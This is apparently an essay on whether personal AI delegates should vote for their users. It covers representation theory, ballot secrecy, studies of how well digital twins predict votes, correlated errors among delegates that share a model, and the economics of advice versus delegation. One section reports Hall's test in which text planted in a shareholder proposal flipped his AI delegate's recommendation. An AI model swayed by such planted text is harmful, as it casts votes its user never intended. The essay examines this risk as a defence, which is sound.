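Newer accounts can have built-in rules. Ana could give her AI a key that expires in December and works only for votes on small grants, so the AI couldn't sell her tokens. These limits protect Ana from her AI, but they don't address the objection of members who would rather software didn't vote at all.

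### A judgment as well as a preference

If a vote only recorded what each member wants, and Ana's AI could predict her vote on the roof levy perfectly, the cooperative would lose nothing by counting the prediction. *Democracy on Mars 3*, on the blog tantum, distinguishes AI that learns to predict a voter's answers from AI that advises the voter as she works them out. Prediction can replace Ana only if she already has an answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on improving or replacing democratic institutions with AI for making strong assumptions about how democracy works, often without stating them. The assumption that voters already have their answers is probably one of these.

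On another view, voting is an exercise of judgment. To vote on the levy, Ana has to judge what the cooperative ought to do, including about the pensioner on the third floor who can't pay €4,000. She may have no view on that until she thinks about it. Even if an AI correctly guessed what she would have concluded, she would not have made the judgment herself, just as correctly guessing what a jury would have decided does not produce a verdict.

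But election law doesn't require voters to justify their choices. Ballots cast out of habit, or for the better-looking candidate, count in full. A defender of AI delegates can fairly ask why a considered prediction is worse than a careless vote. The best answer is that the law protects the opportunity to judge, whether or not a person uses it. That answer works well for a director or a juror, who has a duty to consider the case. It is less persuasive for Ana's few shares, which she may vote in her own interest or not at all.

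### Minds that change in discussion

In theories of deliberative democracy, a decision's legitimacy comes largely from the discussion that precedes it. As Weinberg (2026) summarises the idea in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, people must exchange reasons on equal terms and be open to changing their views, because adding up their preferences isn't enough. An AI delegate that knows only what Ana thought last year would bring a fixed position to a meeting held partly to let people change their minds.

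A better delegate could respond to arguments. Suppose a neighbour produces a surveyor's report on the roof, and Ana's AI switches her vote on the levy from no to yes. Ana hasn't read the report, so she still thinks the levy is a waste of money. When the bill arrives, she will feel that her neighbours imposed it on her, although the minutes record that she supported it.

Weinberg's argument is theoretical and includes no data on how often people change their minds. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls provide some evidence. They survey a random sample of people before and after small-group discussions with balanced briefings, and opinions have often changed considerably. But few voters ever spend a weekend deliberating like this. The argument is therefore stronger for the cooperative's meeting, where 41 households could discuss the roof together, than for a national election,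 in which most people decide at home.

A longer-term worry is that people who stop taking part will lose the ability to. In *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, DemocracyNext published a text by an AI that Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, runs. The text compares letting AI make every decision to sending a robot to the gym and expecting one's own muscles to grow. This comparison works only if voting itself builds the ability to self-govern. Ana might get more practice at self-government than she does now if she let her AI handle the approval of the minutes and spent the evening arguing about the roof.

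### The voter who can prove how she voted

A landlord offers his tenants €50 each to vote against a rent cap. With a secret ballot, they can take the money and vote for the cap anyway, so the bribe achieves very little. If the tenants use AI delegates, he can ask each tenant to show him the delegate's instructions and its record of the vote. He could also ask the delegate himself how it will vote next time. An employer could threaten workers instead of paying them, and check their votes in the same way.

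That is why voters may not simply waive secrecy. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, treats secrecy as both a right and a duty in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, and wants officials to disqualify any ballot paper whose content a voter has disclosed. The Carter Center's *Election Obligations & Standards Database* quotes the same principle from the Commission's code on elections. The referendum code also calls for banning "family voting" and any other control by one voter over another's vote. An AI company isn't a voter, so that wording doesn't quite cover it. But a company that can use a software update to change how its delegates weigh taxes against services could control far more votes than the head of any family.

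Designers could hide the record from everyone, Ana included, but then she couldn't check whether her AI had voted as she wanted. Estonia has a better remedy. People who vote online there can vote again, and only the last vote counts, so a vote buyer can't know whether the seller later replaced the vote. AI delegates could offer the same kind of override, provided the app didn't reveal that someone had used it. This would be harder on a blockchain, where Xia and colleagues warn that an agent's recorded activity leaks its owner's intentions.

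This argument applies only where voting is secret. If the cooperative votes by a show of hands, everyone already knows how Ana voted on the roof, so an AI's log of her vote reveals nothing new.

### Representation and prediction

People who propose AI delegates often call them representatives. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed that this word covers several relationships. A person may represent others because they authorised her beforehand, because they can hold her to account afterwards, or because she resembles them, as a typical villager represents the village. Pitkin thought none of these was enough alone. In her account, a representative acts in people's interests, uses her own judgment, remains responsive to them, and owes them an explanation if she goes against their wishes.

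Being able to predict Ana's votes does not give an AI the authority to cast them. An opinion poll's sample may match the electorate almost exactly, but that does not entitle the people in it to pass a law. If the cooperative's rules allow proxies, Ana can appoint a cousin who disagrees with her about nearly everything, and the cousin's vote will be valid. A stranger who had trained a model on her emails could predict her vote far better than the cousin could, but would have no right to cast it.

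Accuracy and authority are separate, and evidence of one can't make up for a lack of the other. But Ana could authorise her AI as deliberately as she would her cousin, and if the cooperative changed its rules to accept that, the objection about authority would no longer apply.

Pitkin's demand for an explanation is harder to meet. If the AI applies Ana's instructions, it exercises little judgment and she can defend the vote herself. If it weighs the arguments about the roof and votes differently than she would have, someone should be able to tell her why. The AI can give reasons, but it has nothing to lose if she rejects them, whereas human representatives know they may have to justify a vote, and this affects how they cast it.

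### Who votes now

The case for AI delegates, including Vitalik Buterin's proposal for personal voting agents, starts from people's limited attention. DAOs illustrate this well. Xia and colleagues cite research that puts average turnout in DAO votes at 6.3 per cent, with the largest tenth of voters controlling 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Another study they cite covers more than 370 proposals in two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, and finds that as few as three to five voters could decide most of them. It would be unfair to compare an AI delegate with a well-informed member who attends the debate, because very few members do that.

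The same is true of shares. Someone who saves through an investment fund typically leaves the votes to the fund's manager and never learns how the manager used them. Some large managers now let savers choose among a few standard voting policies, but that choice reveals less about a saver's opinions than an hour's conversation with a personal AI would.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders extend the argument to politics in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Elections convey very little information, because a voter chooses one of two or three candidates and the winner claims a mandate on many questions the campaign never addressed. Ballot initiatives are more specific but allow only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of one badly worded clause, and it may be years before voters can consider it again. Voters with AI proxies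 could answer hundreds of detailed questions, as often as needed. The most radical version of their proposal resembles Lavi's plan, with millions of proxies voting on laws and asking users directly about the issues those users care about most.

Schneier and Sanders also argue that AI proxies could make voting more equal. Poorer people vote less, and a minority spread thinly across many districts may never elect anyone. Both groups would have more influence if everybody had an equally good proxy. But a rich user with a better model would gain an advantage that the principle of one person, one vote is meant to prevent.

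They acknowledge that a proxy might misread its user, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To reduce misreadings, they suggest that it guess its user's answer to a new question and then check with her, so that it learns how often to ask and she learns how far to trust it. They worry most that citizens who let proxies argue for them might end up believing the AI's version of their views, because people form political preferences by debating. For now, they want AI to support people's own engagement, and they call proxies that cast votes far more speculative than proxies that advise.

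The comparison with today's absentees also ignores how absence affects the result. Suppose 15 of the 41 households come to the meeting, discuss the roof for two hours and back the levy by 11 to 4. The other 26 have AI delegates, which vote 18 to 8 against. The levy fails by 22 votes to 19, and most of the households that discussed the problem are outvoted, mainly by households that didn't. If the 26 had stayed away as usual, those who cared enough to come would have made the decision, but each absent household would have had to pay €4,000 that it may not have wanted to spend. Whether people prefer the result with AI delegates will depend on whether they value equal influence more than informed discussion.

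### When delegating to a better judge does harm

Some organisations already let members pass their votes to others. In liquid democracy, each person may vote directly or delegate to someone she trusts, who may delegate in turn, so one person can end up casting many votes. Members can usually take their votes back at any time. Delegation does not always improve a group's decisions, even when weaker judges delegate to stronger ones.

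In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2018), the computer scientists Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia study a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each voter has some probability of getting it right, and she can delegate only to neighbours in a social network who are more likely to be right than she is. The gain from delegation is

gain = P(group is right with delegation) − P(group is right when everyone votes).

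They want a method of delegating votes to have two properties. "Positive gain" means that in at least some large networks, delegation helps by more than some fixed amount. "Do no harm" means that in every network, any loss from delegation shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They prove that no method has both properties if it is "local", meaning that each voter decides using only what she knows about her own neighbours.

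Suppose the cooperative's 41 members vote on whether the roof will last another winter. One member is a retired roofer, who is right 80 per cent of the time. The other 40 are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If all 41 vote, the majority is right about 91 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If the other 40 delegate their votes to the roofer, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, even though each of them chose a better judge. The gap would widen with more members, because the majority's accuracy would approach 100 per cent while the roofer's stayed at 80.

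If the ordinary members were right only 45 per cent of the time, delegation would help a lot, because the majority would be right about 30 per cent of the time and the roofer 80 per cent. But a member who knows only that the roofer is better than she is can't tell which case she is in. Kahng and his co-authors also describe a central method that avoids the problem under certain conditions by limiting how many votes one person can collect.

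Later results are more encouraging. Xia and colleagues report that Berinsky and co-authors studied more realistic patterns of delegation, such as people delegating more when they feel less confident, and found that liquid democracy then has probabilistic versions of both properties. Roughly, delegation works if it raises average competence without concentrating too many votes. But in two experiments by Campbell and co-authors, people delegated two to three times as often as the theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have if everybody had voted.

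A personal AI votes only for its own user, so formally nobody accumulates votes. But delegates that share a language model may also share its slant, as Špecián's advisers might, and that would concentrate the votes in practice. The mathematics also assumes that the question has a correct answer. That is true of whether the roof will last the winter, but not of whether the pensioner should pay as much as everybody else, and a more accurate judge is not obviously a better person to decide the second question.

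### What people say they want

In a 2026 survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents how they would most like their community to handle decisions. The most popular answer, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, which is close to an advice-only limit. Another 8.4 per cent chose a human who decides for them, and 3.7 per cent chose an AI that does so.

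The sample doesn't represent any country or the world. CIP recruited participants online through a research platform, and 67 per cent were under 35. One might expect such a group to like AI more than most people do, which makes the 3.7 per cent more striking.

Answers varied considerably with the task. Only 9.5 per cent would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, but 26.6 per cent would let one represent their arguments. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting. 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted an AI to decide community matters. Many participants evidently think that being good at deciding doesn't give an AI the right to decide, which is consistent with Pitkin's distinction. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group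 agreed that humans should decide because they, unlike the AI, are affected by the result.

None of the questions quite describes Ana's choice, because an AI that decides for a community differs from one that casts a single member's vote according to her known views. Few participants can have tried either, and CIP suspects that attitudes may change. The survey also measures what people want for themselves, whereas a voting rule has to cover people who want different things. In a cooperative of 41 households, 3.7 per cent is one or two households. If they were allowed to use AI delegates, the other 39 or 40 would still be bound by a levy that the delegates' votes had decided.

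## How well would an AI vote as its user would?

If the cooperative changes its rules to admit AI delegates, Ana will want to know, before switching one on, how often it would vote as she would. Whether even a perfect prediction of her vote should count is a separate question. Researchers have tested language models on survey answers, policy proposals and past elections, and most of their headline figures fall between 70 and 90 per cent. But the figures measure different things, and some would be nearly as high if the AI knew nothing about the person.

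### Repeating an old answer and predicting a new one

A good test of whether an AI would vote as its user would has to include questions that the user's earlier answers don't settle, because many of the AI's votes would be on new questions. For example, Ana emailed a neighbour last spring that she would never vote for another levy. If her AI finds that email and votes against a levy for the roof, it has mostly looked up her answer. Her vote is harder to predict if the motion is to let the empty ground-floor flat to a nursery, an idea she has never thought about.

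Much of the evidence concerns "digital twins", language models that are given a person's earlier answers and predict how she would answer other questions. In one early study, Park and co-authors interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on a standard American social survey. A score of 1 would mean that the twins predicted people's answers as well as those people repeated their own two weeks later. Twins given just demographic details scored 0.74, so the interviews added only 0.09. On economic games, the interview twins scored 0.66.

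Dividing by people's own consistency raises the scores, though it is reasonable, since nobody can predict an answer that the person herself would change within a fortnight. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 dataset, in which 2,058 people each answered 500 questions and the researchers held back 88 of the questions as a test. The twins' accuracy was 72 per cent before the division and 88 per cent after it. The lower figure is more relevant to Ana, because the cooperative counts the vote that her delegate casts on the night.

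Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, news and hiring algorithms, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for coming close. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

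| What the model had | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The long questionnaire, which took people almost two and a half hours, hardly made the twins more accurate than 14 facts did. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people. Suppose two neighbours rate their support for a nursery at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both is one point off each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second prediction gets the difference between them right. A delegate needs to capture such differences, because otherwise every member's delegate would cast roughly the same vote. The correlation was still only 0.20, which is weak, and it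 was even lower on political questions.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results than Peng and colleagues, using a long-running German household survey. They built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation 0.59. One likely reason for the gap is that their test questions came from the same survey as the background answers, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. The German survey covers work, family and household matters, where one answer often helps predict another. Its results are still useful for building a delegate, because the twins did better with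 more of a person's history, though with diminishing returns. When given the full history, they did better with the person's original answers than with a summary of them.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, partly from text they had written. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average, and only a few combinations of model and trait produced predictions that were clearly specific to the person. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a delegate can predict how its particular user would vote. If most members of the cooperative vote yes on most motions, a delegate that always votes yes will have a low average error, but it will be wrong whenever Ana wants to vote no.

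### Policy proposals and company votes

A chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reprints a 2024 study of choices that are closer to voting than answers to surveys about personality and household life. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half, using only each person's demographic details and self-reported political orientation.

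The best model, Llama 2, predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly, and the next best, GPT-3.5, predicted 70.4 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. A harder test was to beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so their predictions reflected more of people's preferences than party loyalty.

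These models weren't really personal delegates, because two people with the same age, sex, education, location and politics would get the same vote, even if one had spent her life campaigning against the chosen policy. The models also did better for left-wing and college-educated volunteers. Before training, they always picked whichever policy came first, and even the trained models sometimes changed their answer when the order changed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. Gudiño-Rosero concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind.

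Tests on shareholder votes have barely begun. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI representatives for people who save through investment funds, but reports no test of its own. The researchers suggest collecting people's votes on existing shareholder proposals and checking whether a model can predict them. That test would work for a delegate meant to copy its user. They also hope that AI could eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. This prediction is much harder to check, because she never casts the better-informed vote.

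In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes creating a delegate by writing out his views on corporate governance with Claude. He then asked it about a real proposal calling on Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, which he chose as a hard case because the subject is politically charged. The delegate recommended a vote against, for the reasons Hall would have given. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one vote, and Hall both wrote the instructions and judged the answer.

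In a separate test, Hall had an AI imitate the proxy adviser ISS, and it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals. But ISS has stated principles to copy, while most people have never written theirs down. Hall also gives no baseline. If ISS had opposed 30 of the 35, a program that always answered "against" would have scored 86 per cent. Small changes in the wording of Hall's instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement, so Ana might get a different vote if she described the same views in slightly different words.

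### When mistakes cancel out

A delegate that is wrong one time in five might not matter much to the group, even though it sounds unacceptable to Ana. The total hardly changes if about as many members' votes switch from yes to no as from no to yes.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a measure through AI delegates, and 55 per cent of them favour it. In the first row of the table below, the delegates misrecord 20 per cent of the votes on each side. In the second row, they misrecord 25 per cent of supporters' votes and 10 per cent of opponents' votes.

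| Errors | Yes votes from 5,500 supporters | Yes votes from 4,500 opponents | Result | Votes recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 20% on each side | 4,400 | 900 | 53% yes, passes | 80% |
| Uneven: 25% of supporters, 10% of opponents | 4,125 | 450 | 45.75% yes, fails | 81.75% |

With even errors, the lead shrinks but the measure still passes. With uneven errors it fails, although these delegates are slightly *more* accurate on average. In general, if a share *p* of people favour the measure, and the delegates misrecord a share *a* of supporters and a share *b* of opponents, the recorded yes vote is

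recorded yes = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

A company that advertises only its delegates' average accuracy therefore doesn't tell the group whether the errors favour one side, which is what the group most needs to know.

Errors that are equally likely on both sides are more likely to change the result in a small group. If Ana's 41 households favour the levy by 23 to 18 and each delegate has an 80 per cent chance of voting as its household would, mistakes will reverse the result about 28 per cent of the time. With 10,000 voters split in the same proportion and independent mistakes, that would practically never happen.

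The effect of prediction errors also depends on the voting rule. Fulay and colleagues note that an investment fund could cast all its shares with the majority of its investors or split them in proportion to the investors' predicted views. With the uneven errors above, a fund that splits its shares casts 45.75 per cent of them for the measure instead of the correct 55 per cent. A fund that follows the predicted majority wrongly casts all its shares against the measure.

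Predictions can also help a group estimate how popular a policy is among all its members when only a few have given their views. In the Brazilian study, the choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for only around 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 per cent. When the initial sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. A cooperative could use such an estimate to decide which motions need a long discussion, without counting any prediction as a vote.

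In practice, however, errors often favour one side. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Llama model profiles of Americans who had reported their votes in a large election survey. The profiles included race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 5,141 voters in the 2020 election, both models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, but Claude's estimate of the overall result was off by 3.1 percentage points, which could be enough to name the wrong winner in a close race.

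The errors within groups were much larger. Claude put the Democratic share among men 10.6 points too low and among women 3.5 points too high, so it made the difference between men and women more than three times as large as it was. In the whole electorate these errors partly cancelled out, but in a trade union with mostly male members they wouldn't. (The 85 per cent may not carry over to the roof levy either. Ideology is a strong clue to how an American votes for president, and Ana's neighbours have no party line on roofs.)

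Qi and colleagues tried several remedies, with little success. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 per cent of voters. An instruction not to under-represent a voter's racial group raised Claude's largest racial error in 2020 from 12 to 26 points, though that group had only 89 people. Leaving gender out of the profile cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. But leaving race out made Claude underestimate the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points, when it had been within a point before. A designer would need to test each group to know whether a delegate is fairer when it knows less about its user, or more.

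### When thousands of delegates share a model

Large groups are protected from random mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. Let *r* be the correlation between any two delegates' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the delegates always err together in the same direction. For *n* delegates, the effective number of independent voters is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

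With 10,000 delegates and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number of independent delegates is 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99. Adding more delegates barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 100. All 10,000 people still have a vote, but their delegates' errors average out only as well as those of 99 independent delegates.

In the example with even errors, the expected result was 53 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the recorded result will typically be within half a point of that. With a correlation of *r* = 0.01, it typically varies by about four points, and the measure fails roughly 23 per cent of the time even though most people want it. That is almost as unreliable as the vote among 41 households. The 0.01 is only an illustration, and the studies here don't measure *r* for votes, but there are good reasons to expect it to be above zero.

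The main problem is that an AI delegate's answer mixes information about its user with the model's own default. When it has little information, it relies on the default, which is the same for everyone who uses the model. Peng and colleagues found that answers from AI "twins" of particular people varied less than the people's own answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, the twins were also closer to a model with no personal information than to the people they were meant to imitate. Delegates that share a model may also misread a misleadingly worded motion in the same way.

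Something similar happens outside the laboratory on Habermolt, a site where agents deliberate for their users. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Having a longer profile of the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The measure doesn't test whether the opinions were accurate, and users who agree will have similar opinions anyway. Interview-based opinions were also rare, and probably came from the keenest users. But two thirds of the people in a discussion would be unlikely to choose the same opening phrase independently.

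How an AI votes for someone also depends on its instructions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared having a model predict how a person would vote with having it vote for what it estimated would serve her interests. The experiment used 100 invented voter profiles, so it can't show how accurate either method is for real people. On contested issues, Claude Sonnet's predictions matched its own default position for 57 per cent of the profiles. When it voted for the person's interests and gave most weight to the long term, this rose to 72 per cent. For GPT-4o, it rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

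On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, the same method moved votes towards the experts' views. But the models' defaults already matched those views, so the experiment can't show whether the votes moved because of good judgement or a pull towards the default. If Ana and her neighbours all tell their delegates to "vote for whatever is best for me", they will probably get more similar votes, and more similar mistakes, than if they say "vote as I would".

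Using several companies' models should lower the correlation, though perhaps not by much. Claude and Llama both underestimated the Democratic share among men in all three elections that Qi and colleagues studied. In the Brazilian study, the majority of the six models estimated the group's preferences no better than a single model did.

### Asking the user

A delegate could avoid some errors by asking when it isn't sure, as Buterin proposes. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this idea with people who fill in surveys for pay. Their twins answered a question only when the model was more than 75 per cent confident, and otherwise left it to the person. The twins answered 51.1 per cent of the questions, so Ana would still have to answer about half herself. The twins' answers differed from the person's by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That is fairly close for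 a survey, but a single point can separate someone who is neutral from someone who is slightly in favour.

This approach also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Claude's near-perfect consistency across repeated runs gives reason to doubt this, because it repeated its mistakes as steadily as its correct answers. A delegate that consistently misjudged Ana might never ask her.

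Users could correct the remaining errors afterwards, but on Habermolt they seldom do. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the low rate of corrections is not evidence that the agents represented their users' opinions accurately.

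### When someone tampers with the proposal

The errors described so far were accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately. Hall's delegate at first agreed with him in opposing the Microsoft proposal. He then planted text in the proposal, and the delegate changed its recommendation from against to for, although his instructions and opinions had not changed. An accuracy test that uses only honest proposals would miss this weakness, and the people who write proposals usually care how the vote turns out. If many delegates share a model, the same planted text might work on many of them at once.

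Limiting the AI to advice doesn't remove the problem. Ana's AI could read a doctored motion about the roof and recommend a yes as readily as it would vote yes. But a recommendation leaves her some time to notice before she votes. If she expected a no, she can ask the AI for its reasons, read the motion or ring a neighbour. Hall writes that he won't let his delegate vote unsupervised again any time soon. He noticed the problem because he already knew how he wanted to vote, but if Ana has no opinion about the motion yet, a yes may not strike her as odd.

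## When is it better to take advice and decide than to delegate the decision?

A recommendation gives Ana time to catch a mistake or a planted instruction before she votes. But an AI that can only advise her may tell her less than it knows if its aims differ slightly from hers. In economists' simple mathematical models of this problem, advice does less well than one might expect.

### What a biased adviser reveals

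In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser knows a fact that someone else needs for a decision. The adviser sends a message, and the other person then decides. Nobody can check the message, and sending it has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff.

Suppose Ana has to choose how long to fix her electricity price, from 0 to 20 months. Her AI can tell which length is best for her, while she thinks every length is equally likely to be best. But the company behind the AI earns more from long contracts, so it has tuned the AI to aim for a contract two months longer than the best one for her, and Ana knows this.

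If Ana simply believed the AI, it would name a figure two months too high. She would learn to subtract two months, the company would have the AI add four, and soon an exact figure would tell her nothing. Vaguer messages can survive. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

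In this case the AI can send at most two useful messages, "under six months" and "over six months". Ana chooses three months after the first and 13 after the second, the middle of each interval. If the best length is exactly six months, the AI aims for eight, which is five months from both of her choices, so the two messages serve it equally well. At any other length, the true message brings Ana's choice closer to the AI's target, so it has no reason to lie.

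To compare cases, economists put the range on a scale from 0 to 1 and write *b* for the adviser's bias, which is 0.1 here. Ana's loss is the square of the distance between her decision and the best one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, shows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one before. With *N* messages, her average loss is therefore

loss with advice = 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

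The first term is what she would lose with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, so a larger bias allows fewer messages.

### When delegation costs less

Ana could instead let the AI choose the contract. It would always pick one two months too long, so her loss would be *b*². Or she could ignore the AI and choose ten months, the middle of the range, which would give her an average loss of 1/12.

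| Bias | Delegate | Take the best advice, then decide | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one month) | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (two months) | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 (six months) | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the typical error is two months if Ana delegates, about three and a half if she takes advice and nearly six if she decides alone. With a bias of 0.3, the advice contains no information, and she does slightly better by deciding alone than by delegating.

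Wouter Dessein compared advice with delegation in 2002, building on Crawford and Sobel's model. *Accept or Reject* reports that both he and Ottaviani, in *The Economics of Advice* (2000), found that delegation beats communication when the bias is small. The formula shows why for Ana's contract. With two or more messages, its second term alone is at least *b*², the whole loss from delegation, so advice that carries any information always gives her a larger loss than delegation does. Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice carries no information. Delegation still beats deciding alone up to a bias of about 0.29, and above that Ana should decide for herself.

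Taking advice and then deciding is therefore never the single best choice in this version of the model, which counts against a blanket advice-only rule. Ana's loss from following that rule instead of delegating is proportionally largest when the AI's aims are close to hers. With a bias of 0.05, her loss is more than six times as large under advice as under delegation. Keeping a veto over the AI's choice also typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

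Votes and signatures are often yes-or-no choices. For these, *Accept or Reject* finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome if the decision-maker has no information of her own. Suppose Ana thinks the repair levy could leave her anywhere from €4,000 worse off to €4,000 better off, with every value equally likely. Her AI has the true figure but is biased towards repairs, and recommends a yes unless she would lose more than €1,000. She follows a "yes" because the levy is then worth €1,500 to her on average, and a "no" because she would lose more than €1,000. Her vote is therefore the same as the one the AI would have cast if she had delegated the decision.

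If Ana knows something relevant, for example that she plans to sell the flat next year, she can overrule the AI. So the value of keeping a yes-or-no decision depends heavily on whether she has anything to base it on besides her AI's recommendation.

### Assumptions that favour advice

Delegation does so well in these models partly because the adviser exaggerates strategically, which an AI might not do. If Ana's AI always names a figure two months too high, however she responds, she can subtract two months and get the right answer. She then loses nothing by taking advice, while delegating still leads to a loss of *b*². This depends on the bias staying the same, and a company could retune its model once it noticed customers correcting for it.

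She also has to know the bias, and delegating to an AI whose bias she doesn't know can be costly. Suppose nine AI assistants in ten have a bias of 0.1 and the tenth has a bias of 1, so it signs contracts 20 months too long. If nothing stops that assistant from going past the end of the scale, the average loss from delegating to an unknown one is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

which is worse than deciding alone. Squaring the losses makes one very bad assistant outweigh nine good ones. If Ana keeps the decision, she can at least refuse a 35-month contract when she sees it. For a personal AI this is probably the most important exception, since few users have any way to measure how far their assistant leans, or in which direction.

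The standard model also assumes that Ana can't check what the adviser tells her. If her AI has to attach the supplier's own price for every contract length, it can't invent a price. If it recommends 18 months and omits the six-month price, she should suspect that the six-month contract is a good deal. An adviser that expects this has a reason to show that price too. Advice then loses much less information, though Ana has to read the attachments to benefit.

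An adviser may also choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* finds that an expert who will make the decision learns what is best for himself and does that. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker knows that she will discount advice based on research into what is best for him. In some cases this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then works better than delegation. Ana's AI might search more widely if it had to convince her than if it could sign the first contract that met its own target.

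The risk of irreversible loss is another reason to prefer advice. Small errors average out over many decisions, but Ana's AI could give up her legal claim with a single letter accepting a settlement. If the AI only recommends accepting, she can still ask a lawyer first. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't intervene before it is complete.

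Finally, the models include only the decision-maker's losses. Kolt argues that aligning one AI with one user is too narrow an aim, because an agent that serves its user perfectly can still harm other people. Even an AI with no bias from Ana's point of view could vote for a cheap repair that leaves the pensioner on the third floor with a leak. If the AI could only advise, Ana might still vote the same way, but her neighbours would have a chance to change her mind first.

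### When an act is worth checking

These exceptions don't mean that Ana should check everything. A simple rule is to check an act when

cost of checking < chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from the error.

The cost of checking includes any harm from waiting for her, such as an offer that expires while she is on a plane. The figures below are invented, with her time valued at €20 an hour.

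Reading the terms of the electricity contract takes Ana 15 minutes, which is worth €5 of her time. Suppose the AI misreads one offer in 20, Ana would catch four in five of those mistakes by reading the terms, and a mistake costs €351, as it did when her AI mistook an introductory price for the whole year's rate. Checking saves €14 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × €351), so it is worth doing. If the AI misread only one offer in 100, checking would save less than €3, and she should let it sign.

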